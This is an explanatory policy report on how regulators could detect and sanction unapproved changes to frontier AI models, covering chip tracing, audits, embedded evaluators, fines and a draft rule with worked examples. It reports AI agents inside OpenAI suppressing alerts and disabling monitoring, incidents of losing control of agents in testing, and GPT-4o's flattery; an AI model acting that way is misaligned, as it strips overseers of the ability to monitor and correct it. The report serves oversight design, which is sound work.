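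New chips are easier to follow. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced processors, and only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. Of 20.2 million chips already sold, the research group Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million without a known owner. But investigators can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch has identified the buildings that hold about 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large sites.

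Satellites can help find data centres. A site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and usually has cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. An experimental classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. This was a single small test, and intelligence agencies may do better.

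A site too small for satellites to recognise can still do a lot of training if it has enough time. At half their peak speed, 1,000 H100s would reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in

10²⁵ ÷ (1,000 × 4.945 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2.0 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 234 days

They would pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty in just over three weeks. Physical searches also can't show what a known site is doing. From outside, a company that is retraining an old model may look much like one that is serving customers.

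### Cloud bills, job records and model versions

Cloud providers need to know who rented their chips, how many and for how long to bill their customers. A developer that declared no large training runs would struggle to explain a bill for 10,000 chips for six weeks, but two hours of fine-tuning would barely show. Cloud records also leave out any chips the developer owns. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would make compute providers verify their customers' identities.

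A company's own compute accounts can list every job, however small, as OpenAI's Control Room does. The enforcer then has to check that the job descriptions are true. Several proposals would have inspectors rerun part of a declared training run to see whether they get the same result. Others would measure power use and network traffic outside the chips. These methods could expose a false description of a job, but they can't find a job the company ran on chips the inspectors don't know about.

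An inspector could check for changes to a model using a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one parameter would almost certainly change the string. The company could file the hash of each approved model, prompt and filter, and the inspector could later compare it with the hash of the version in use without taking a copy of the files. Software companies already use hashes routinely, but using them to enforce AI approvals would be new. A hash doesn't show whether a change matters, so the inspector would still need the company's written reasons for it.

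AI models can interfere with a company's records. California's attorney general noted that OpenAI had reported in October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Inspectors would therefore need logs on a separate system that the agents couldn't alter.

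### Testing a released model

An enforcer can also question a released model as any customer would and compare its answers with those of the approved version. The test questions should stay secret so that the company can't train the model on them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that MLCommons, an industry consortium, keeps reserve prompts for its AILuminate benchmark so that it can rotate them.

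Small samples can mislead. Suppose an approved model succeeds in 20 of 100 hacking tasks and the current version succeeds in 30 of 100. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is

√(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 100 + 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.061

The rise of 0.10 is 1.6 standard errors, so it could plausibly be luck. With 400 tasks for each version, the same rise would be 3.3 standard errors, which would be strong evidence of a change. The enforcer would need a sample of that size for each ability it wanted to check. Even then, it would miss models a company uses only internally, and effects nobody thought to measure, such as GPT-4o's flattery.

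### Licences built into chips

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that can inspect the data and instructions going in and out. The second processor could block computations above a set size unless the owner had an unexpired licence. It could also confirm that a model had used less compute than a set limit without revealing the exact amount. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys, and it could also destroy the chip.

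This design could cover some changes that don't involve training. The processor could allow a model to run only on approved chips with particular safeguards in place, so an engineer who switched off a required filter would also stop the model. But if the processor checked only that the filter was running, an engineer might still be able to loosen it.

Nobody has built the whole system. Some chips already encrypt data while they process it, but as of April 2025 this protection did not yet work for jobs spread across several AI chips, such as frontier training. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their design is feasible, but expect that early versions may have to compromise on security. The table compares this system with the other sources of evidence.

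| Evidence | Changes it can reveal | What it misses | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip ownership | A company acquiring enough chips for a large run | How the company uses them | Exists, with gaps |
| Satellite images and power use | Construction of a large data centre | Small or well-hidden sites; all edits to prompts and filters | Exists; automatic recognition is experimental |
| Cloud customer records | Large runs on rented chips | Runs on the developer's own chips; most small changes | Bills exist; a general duty to report them is a proposal |
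| Company compute accounts | Small runs and internal use | Anything the company leaves out | Exists in some companies; outside checks by rerunning jobs are a proposal |
| Hashes of approved versions | Any edit to a registered model, prompt or filter | The importance of the edit; unregistered copies | The technique exists; its use for approvals is a proposal |
| Tests of released models | Changes in the abilities tested | Internal models and unexpected effects | Exists |
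| Licences in chips | Large unlicensed runs; removal of a required safeguard | Chips without the device; subtle edits | Proposal |

### Divided runs, relabelled work and undeclared compute

An inspector can apply an aggregation rule to a divided run only if they know that the parts belong to the same project. A record of which earlier model version each run started from would make that much easier to establish.

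Relabelling is harder to detect because the company may declare the right amount of compute but misstate what it was used for. It could describe training as serving customers, or research into new abilities as safety work. An inspector would have to check what a sample of jobs did instead of adding up the categories in the accounts.

Inspecting a company's declared records won't reveal chips that it uses but hasn't declared. To find those, the enforcer has to rely on chip sales, power records or people who know about the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say investigators can't rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. They also warn that small sites have fewer potential witnesses because they employ fewer people.

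### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside an AI company and could see many of the records that other outsiders can't. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to admit them, and Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. That month both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes as a pledge by companies to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The Accord is voluntary, so a company that hid a change from its auditor would be breaking a promise, though a false public statement about the change could still break the law.

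The agreements that followed differ widely in what they allow.

| Company | Evaluator | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Assess risks, with six staff and access close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | No access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Anthropic | Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture | Test models and their safeguards | An early-stage agreement, with narrower access than METR's |
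| Anthropic | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Review the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Assess whether models could secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months |
| OpenAI | METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run in the first phase |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Check the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results about models used only internally |
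| OpenAI | Goodfire | Study what happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's access at Anthropic is the broadest. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly dispute. In the first report under these terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable ground for not publishing the evidence, but it wouldn't justify withholding it from a regulator.

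Another problem is who pays the evaluators. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic says the money should eventually come from pooled or government funds. More than 100 AI researchers signed a letter asking that evaluators have no other significant business with frontier companies and take no payment that depends on their findings. A fixed fee would meet the second condition, but an evaluator might still be lenient with a client it wanted to keep. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics such as the former White House adviser David Sacks question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

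Critics say OpenAI's agreements fall well short of Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have very narrow scopes and can't read the company's internal Slack messages. An edit to a prompt might appear only in those messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessment teams and chooses which staff they can meet. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the criticism.

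OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to meet other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships, so the terms may improve. Their main weakness for an approval gate is that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as the newsletter thezvi points out. An assessor could examine one training run thoroughly and never learn that another team had loosened a filter. Anthropic's plans for Accenture do include checking that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

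Evaluators also need enough time and people. Two METR staff members and another researcher spent only six days on site when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. A regulator with full access to a company's logs could easily have the same problem.

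Two California measures concern assessors. When OpenAI announced its support for them as bills, it said SB 813 covered the infrastructure for independent safety assessments and AB 1405 set standards for AI auditors. Such standards could make it harder for a company to choose a lenient assessor. As OpenAI described them, however, neither measure would require a developer to seek approval for a change.

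### Employees as witnesses

Employees may be the only source of evidence about a change that nobody recorded. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, five include whistleblower protections and four include interviews or other human intelligence. In interviews, engineers can also tell inspectors which parts of a system change most often, which helps inspectors decide where to look.

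OpenAI's rules make it harder for staff to speak privately to Apollo. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved as a contact approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. These rules protect against rumours and leaks, but they also give an engineer who wants to report a manager's unapproved change good reason to stay silent.

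OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers may add to that reluctance. According to thezvi, all three had worked closely on METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI ostensibly fired them for sharing information improperly in an outside safety collaboration. The three argue that the new agreements make it easy for the company to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls that in his last week outside auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access, although Altman had already publicly promised access.

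There is too little public evidence to tell whether the dismissals were justified. The researchers are in dispute with their former employer, but they have direct knowledge of how it treated auditors. Even a justified dismissal could discourage other staff from making disclosures if they can't tell which ones the company allows.

California's SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who report certain catastrophic dangers or breaches of the law, but this protection covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who noticed that a filter had been loosened might not qualify. Rules requiring approval for informal changes would need to protect anyone likely to notice one, including contractors, and let them report directly to the regulator.

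### When a fine is large enough

Suppose a company could gain $500 million by releasing an improved model without approval. It has an annual turnover of $20 billion, and the maximum fine is 3% of turnover, the percentage in the EU's AI Act for developers of general-purpose models. The fine would be

0.03 × $20 billion = $600 million

If the company cares only about money and keeps its gain when the regulator catches it, the fine deters it only if the chance of detection, p, satisfies

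p × $600 million > $500 million, so p > 83%

A regulator might achieve that for a huge training run at a declared site, but is very unlikely to for prompt edits. To deter a change worth $500 million with a one-in-ten chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $5 billion, or a quarter of the company's turnover. Most prompt edits are worth far less, so a smaller fine could deter many of them, but only if the company believed that someone might notice.

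Making the company give up its gain as well as pay the fine would help a lot. It would then gain $500 million if it escaped detection and lose $600 million if it didn't, and the required chance of detection would fall to

500 ÷ (500 + 600) ≈ 45%

The regulator would have to work out how much the company had gained. That might be possible for a product on sale, but it would be much harder for a model the company had used only to speed up its research.

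### Suspension, rollback and loss of compute

Suspension can cost a company more than a fine. If the same company had to stop all its sales for 30 days, it would lose about

$20 billion × 30 ÷ 365 ≈ $1.6 billion

in revenue, although it would save some running costs. But customers would lose the service too, as they did when Anthropic switched off Fable 5. A regulator might hesitate to punish so many people for one company's breach, and the company would know that. Suspending only the unapproved version would be a more believable threat.

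An order to restore the last approved version works well for prompts, filters and tools, because the company can usually change them back quickly. For an unapproved model, the regulator would also have to order the company to delete every copy of the new weights. The order would also have to cover other models trained on the unapproved model's output, as an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would. Even then, researchers would keep what they had learned from the run.

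A regulator could instead limit the company's compute. Cloud providers might have to refuse its training jobs for three months while still serving its customers. This would directly punish a company that broke the rules to get ahead in research. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include hardware kill-switches. If all the chips are in monitored buildings, the operator can also cut the power to a whole site, but that would stop harmless work too.

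### Enforcement in Europe and California

The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. As of early December, no fine was publicly known. The Commission could punish a developer for failing to give notice or to manage a serious risk, but not simply for changing a model without approval.

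California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring. The state relies on its Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, which covers harm to a community or a large number of people. Neither law requires a company to get approval for a training run or a model change.

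The suit shows what investigators with legal powers can learn. Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The two figures come from one side of a lawsuit and may reflect different definitions of an incident. Both also depend on OpenAI's own reports, so a full independent search might find more.

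OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also said it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on the July attack. No court had ruled on the claims when IBTimes UK published *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* in November. The case was less than three weeks old in early December.

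The state wants a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A court could find many more violations, for instance by counting each misleading statement separately. But even several thousand violations would cost a company of OpenAI's size very little. Bonta is also asking the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it develops and tests its models, and either order could affect the company far more than the penalties.

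## A draft rule, tested on examples

The seven clauses below show how the parts of an approval gate could fit together. The rule is invented, and so are all the figures in it and in the tests that follow, except those from a named source. It is one of several workable designs. For example, *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) proposes a three-part scheme with no approval step, in which a large change in ability would lead to a new evaluation, a drift in behaviour would lead to updated documents, and a change to a component such as a filter would lead to a log entry.

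| Clause | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The rule covers a model once its training compute exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP, or would do so after the next run. A change means any alteration to the model or its instructions, filters, tools, uses or users, inside or outside the company, whatever the developer calls it. | Keeping an old name doesn't help a developer avoid the rule, just as "or otherwise" closed that route in the 1942 wage order. |
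| 2. Effect test | The developer needs approval for the run that takes a model past 10²⁶ FLOP, for later training above 10²⁵ FLOP, and for any change that raises a score on a listed danger test by more than 5 percentage points or clearly weakens a safeguard. It must give notice of any other change, unless the regulator has listed that type as minor. | Reviewers spend most of their time on changes that add danger, and they hear about new types of change early. |
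| 3. Aggregation | All training of a model counts towards 10²⁶ FLOP, and all training since the last approval counts towards 10²⁵. The developer measures effects against the last approved version. | Dividing the work into small steps gains nothing. |
| 4. Safe harbour | The developer need only log spelling corrections, the full restoration of an approved version, and changes within a plan the regulator has approved. A change falls outside the plan if it alters more than 5% of the model's decisions on subjects the plan doesn't name. | Routine work can continue, but a harmless purpose is not enough. |
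| 5. Emergencies | The developer may pause, withdraw or restrict a model at once. It may also correct a fault that is already doing harm if it reports the correction within a day. It needs approval to keep the correction beyond 14 days, and can't use this clause twice for the same fault. | Urgent repairs don't have to wait, and temporary ones can't quietly become permanent. |
| 6. Change log | Within a day of every change, the developer records what changed, who changed it and why it belongs in its class. It keeps all earlier versions for five years, where its AI agents can't alter them. | An auditor can compare two versions instead of trusting a description. |
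| 7. Sanctions | A developer that makes a change without the required approval must restore the last approved version, give up its gain and pay up to 3% of its turnover. It pays no fine for an honest misclassification that it reports itself. | Taking away the gain makes the fine a stronger deterrent, and the exception gives staff a reason to report mistakes. |

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) supports a test like clause 2 for government agencies that update their own AI systems. It argues that requiring full procedures for every minor adjustment would freeze deployment, and that officials should set the threshold for a "material" change in advance.

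Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether a ban on self-improving AI would cover using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline. Under clause 1 of the draft rule, letting a covered model work on the pipeline for the first time counts as a new use, so the developer must give notice. Later edits to the pipeline don't alter the covered model and need no log entry, though the next training run would still be subject to the compute and effect tests. An engineer could apply the rule when making the change, but it would not slow research that the model speeds up between runs.

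Clause 6 requires more than companies publish now. Abraham and Bucknall found that eight of nine model providers kept public release notes, but the notes mostly covered launches and prices, and only two providers flagged changes relevant to safety. *Silent Revision* (2026) reproduces the change log of Anthropic's compliance framework, which shows that the company revised its threshold for automated AI research in both June and July 2026. The framework's portal no longer had the three earlier versions, so readers could see that the threshold had changed but couldn't compare the wording. Keeping old versions is practical, because the hosting company Replicate already identifies each model version by a hash and keeps earlier ones available.

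### Three more rounds of training

Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and later gives it three further rounds of 1.5 × 10²⁵ each. No single run comes near 10²⁶ FLOP, but the total is

6 × 10²⁵ + 3 × (1.5 × 10²⁵) = 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP

After two rounds the total is 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the developer needs approval before the third. It could avoid applying by cutting the third round to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would bring the total to 9.9 × 10²⁵. Clause 3 prevents developers from avoiding approval by dividing a project, but not by stopping just short of the threshold.

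For models above the threshold, clause 3 also counts the combined effect of changes since the last approved version. In the earlier example of five training rounds, no single round raised the model's break-in score by more than 5 points. But after the second round the score was 26%, 6 points above the last approved version, so the developer would have to apply before putting the second-round version into use.

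### What a narrow update changes elsewhere

Clause 4 uses a measured effect because a developer can describe an update honestly and still be wrong about what it does. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) gave language models further training for narrow purposes and recorded which decisions changed. When an update was aimed at one subject or policy, only about 7% to 36% of the changed decisions fell within its stated scope. One medical update changed 9.9% of the model's decisions on other subjects. Average accuracy on those subjects rose by 1.1 points, so a regulator who checked only that figure would have seen a small improvement.

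The clause limits changes outside the stated subject because a limit on all changes would block useful updates. One of Usama and Qadir's policy updates was aimed at 8.9% of the questions and changed 23.7% of the decisions on them. Even if it had changed nothing else, it would have altered

0.089 × 0.237 ≈ 2.1%

of all decisions. A 2% limit on total change would have stopped it for doing its job.

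Some updates can meet a 5% limit on changes outside their stated subject. Several kinds did when Usama and Qadir also trained the new model to repeat the old one's decisions on ordinary prompts. They could check this with a few hundred to a few thousand prompts, without knowing the right answers. But they worked mainly with multiple-choice questions and with models of up to 72 billion parameters. In open-ended chat, no update met the limit, and processing requests in different batches changed the substance of 11% to 21% of responses even when the model was unchanged. The 5% test might suit a filter that allows or blocks requests, but a developer retraining a chatbot would have to give notice or apply.

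### A developer with 400 changes a year

Suppose a developer makes 400 changes in a year: 4 large training runs, 36 named releases and 360 unannounced changes, of which 6 matter for safety. A reviewer needs 30 days to decide an application, 2 to read a notice and 1 to audit a log entry. If the developer classifies everything correctly, the draft rule might sort the changes like this:

| Change | Approval | Notice | Log only |
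|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Named releases | 10 | 26 | 0 |
| Unannounced changes that matter | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Other unannounced changes | 0 | 54 | 300 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 300 |

If the regulator audits a tenth of the log, the yearly workload under three kinds of gate is

Approval for formal changes only: 40 × 30 = 1,200 reviewer-days

Approval for everything: 400 × 30 = 12,000 reviewer-days

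Draft rule: (20 × 30) + (80 × 2) + (30 × 1) = 790 reviewer-days

For five such developers and 220 working days a year, the regulator would need about 27, 273 or 18 reviewers. The gate for formal changes takes more work than the draft rule and misses all six unannounced changes that matter.

Covering informal changes adds work, but the draft rule still takes less reviewer time than the gate for formal changes because it lets 26 of the 36 named releases go ahead after a notice. Each change that moves from notice to approval adds 28 reviewer-days, so 15 such moves would make the draft rule take more time than that gate. The workload depends mostly on how many changes exceed the 5-point limit, and nobody yet has the data to predict that.

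Nuclear plant operators carry out about 475 brief screenings and 5 full evaluations per reactor each year, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014). These are the operators' own assessments, but they show that a company can screen hundreds of changes a year and examine only a few closely. Reactors change far less from year to year than AI models do, so an AI developer would probably have to examine a larger share.

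### If the developer misfiles three changes

The draft rule relies on the developer to classify its own changes. Suppose it wrongly logs three of the six important ones as minor. Each has a 10% chance of a random audit, so the chance that auditors examine at least one is

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

The regulator would probably notice nothing wrong. With three fewer applications, its workload would even fall, to about 700 reviewer-days.

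Auditors could improve the odds by choosing entries that look risky. *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment?* describes a national trial with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that compared the agency's choice of hazardous-waste sites to inspect with a statistical model's. Inspectors found severe violations 79% more often at the model's sites. Hino, Benami and Brooks (2018), in *Machine Learning for Environmental Monitoring*, estimated that targeting could find over seven times as many water-pollution violations, though Stanford News (2018) reported the same study's range as two to seven times. The 79% is the better guide because it comes from real inspections, while the other figures are calculations of what inspectors would have found at different sites.

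At first, an AI regulator would have no past audits to learn from, so it might start with the types of change most likely to matter. Suppose 60 of the roughly 300 log entries concern retraining, filters or tools. The regulator could examine half of those in its 30 audit days. The table shows the chance of examining at least one of the three misfiled changes under each approach.

| How the regulator chooses entries | Chance of auditing each misfiled change | Chance of auditing at least one |
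|---|---|---|
| At random | 10% | 27% |
| 79% better than random | 17.9% | 45% |
| Seven times better than random | 70% | 97% |
| Half of the 60 risky entries, if all three are among them | 50% | 88% |
| Half of the 60 risky entries, if none is among them | 0% | 0% |
| Every entry | 100% | 100% |

The fifth row shows the danger of relying on targeted audits alone. A developer that knew which entries attracted audits could describe a loosened filter as a routine bug fix. The regulator should therefore choose some audits at random, so that any type of entry could be inspected.

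If an audit takes one day, the regulator could check every entry. The draft rule would then need 600 + 160 + 300 = 1,060 reviewer-days, fewer than the gate for formal changes. It would no longer need fewer once an audit takes about a day and a half. One day seems optimistic for a retrained model, since the auditor may have to test both versions.

The table is also based on the assumption that an auditor who examines a misfiled change will recognise it. In 2009 NRC inspectors sampled 35 items at the San Onofre nuclear plant in California. The sample included the operator's case for replacing its steam generators without a licence amendment, which the inspectors accepted. A tube in one of the new generators leaked in January 2012, and the operator permanently closed the plant the next year. The NRC Office of the Inspector General reported that the agency's experts later found poorly supported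 conclusions in the case and changes of method that the operator had not listed. A former regional official said the NRC would not have approved the design.

Dapas, Dean and Tracy (2015), in *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation*, defended the rule on behalf of the NRC's staff. They attributed the damage to a design error that nobody had recognised, and pointed out that the rule on changes is not meant to verify designs. On either account, the inspectors had picked the right file and still missed the problem. If auditors of an AI developer recognised a misfiled change only half the time, the chance of catching at least one through random audits would fall from 27% to

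1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

### A checklist for a real proposal

These questions can help a reader compare one proposal with another:

1. Does it cover a retrained model that keeps its name, a loosened filter, and a model that never leaves the company?
2. Does it add connected training runs together and compare effects with the last approved version?
3. Can an engineer tell, on the day of a change, whether it needs approval?
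4. How many applications will it produce, and how many reviewers will the office have?
5. What happens if the office misses a deadline?
6. Who besides the developer could discover a misfiled change?
7. Does a breach cost more than it gains, after allowing for the chance of escaping detection?
8. When do emergency permissions end?
9. How will anyone know whether the gate reduces harm?

A large penalty may not satisfy the seventh question. A U.S. Senate bill, S. 2938, would fine developers at least $1 million for each day of violation. At that minimum, a developer that gained $500 million from a violation could continue it for 500 days before the fine matched the gain.

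Regulators easily neglect the ninth. Agri-Pulse, a farming news service, reported that the EPA's inspector general found the agency had no measures of how well its emergency approvals for pesticides protected health and the environment. An AI regulator could avoid this by counting serious incidents from the start and recording how the change behind each one had been classified.

Anthropic's draft bill would create few applications because it relies on court orders instead of approvals. Baker Botts reports that the bill requires a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, for an order. A retrained model with twice the hacking ability might not meet that test. The bill does better on the sixth question because outside evaluators would regularly review each developer and report any imminent risk within 72 hours.

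The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is much stricter. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reads it as a permit system in practice. A new federal department would have complete access to developers' systems and buildings, and the worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years. These powers and penalties are a strong answer to the sixth and seventh questions. But the department's head would decide what counts as "advanced" AI and could keep moving the threshold, so an engineer might find the third question hard to answer. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, say the pause would last until the regulator had clear rules and review processes. Much of the checklist would depend on those rules.

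### Signs that a gate is failing

A growing backlog is the easiest sign to see, although the longest delays may be in reviewing reports that nobody is waiting for. The NRC's inspector general looked at 21 recent updates to plants' safety documents, which staff were supposed to review within 90 days. Staff reviewed 5 on time, 7 late but within a year, and 9 after more than a year. Two of the managers responsible said these reviews were a low priority. An AI regulator could also let notices pile up while answering every application promptly.

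A cluster of changes just below a threshold suggests that companies are adjusting their plans or measurements to avoid review. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (Kepler, Naiker and Stewart, 2023) found about 40% more American mergers than expected just below the values that trigger antitrust review. In an earlier summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the researchers reported that the cluster moved each year when the threshold did and didn't appear in industries exempt from the rule, which makes coincidence unlikely. Large AI training runs are too few for this kind of test, but a regulator could plot the effects of hundreds of smaller changes. If many raised a hacking score by 4.8 points and almost none by 5.2, the regulator should ask how the developers were testing.

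Emergency permissions can also become permanent. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the EPA had repeatedly granted emergency exemptions for the same uses of unregistered pesticides, in one case for 12 years. The EPA now limits most exemptions to one year and quarantine exemptions to three. An expiry date achieves little if the holder can apply again on the same grounds, so clause 5 forbids a second use for the same fault.

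Some signs come from outside the regulator's own files. Customers or researchers may notice that a model's behavior has changed even though its log shows no change, which would mean that the log is incomplete or the developer's tests missed something. The most serious sign would be a run of harmful incidents that investigators traced to changes logged as minor.
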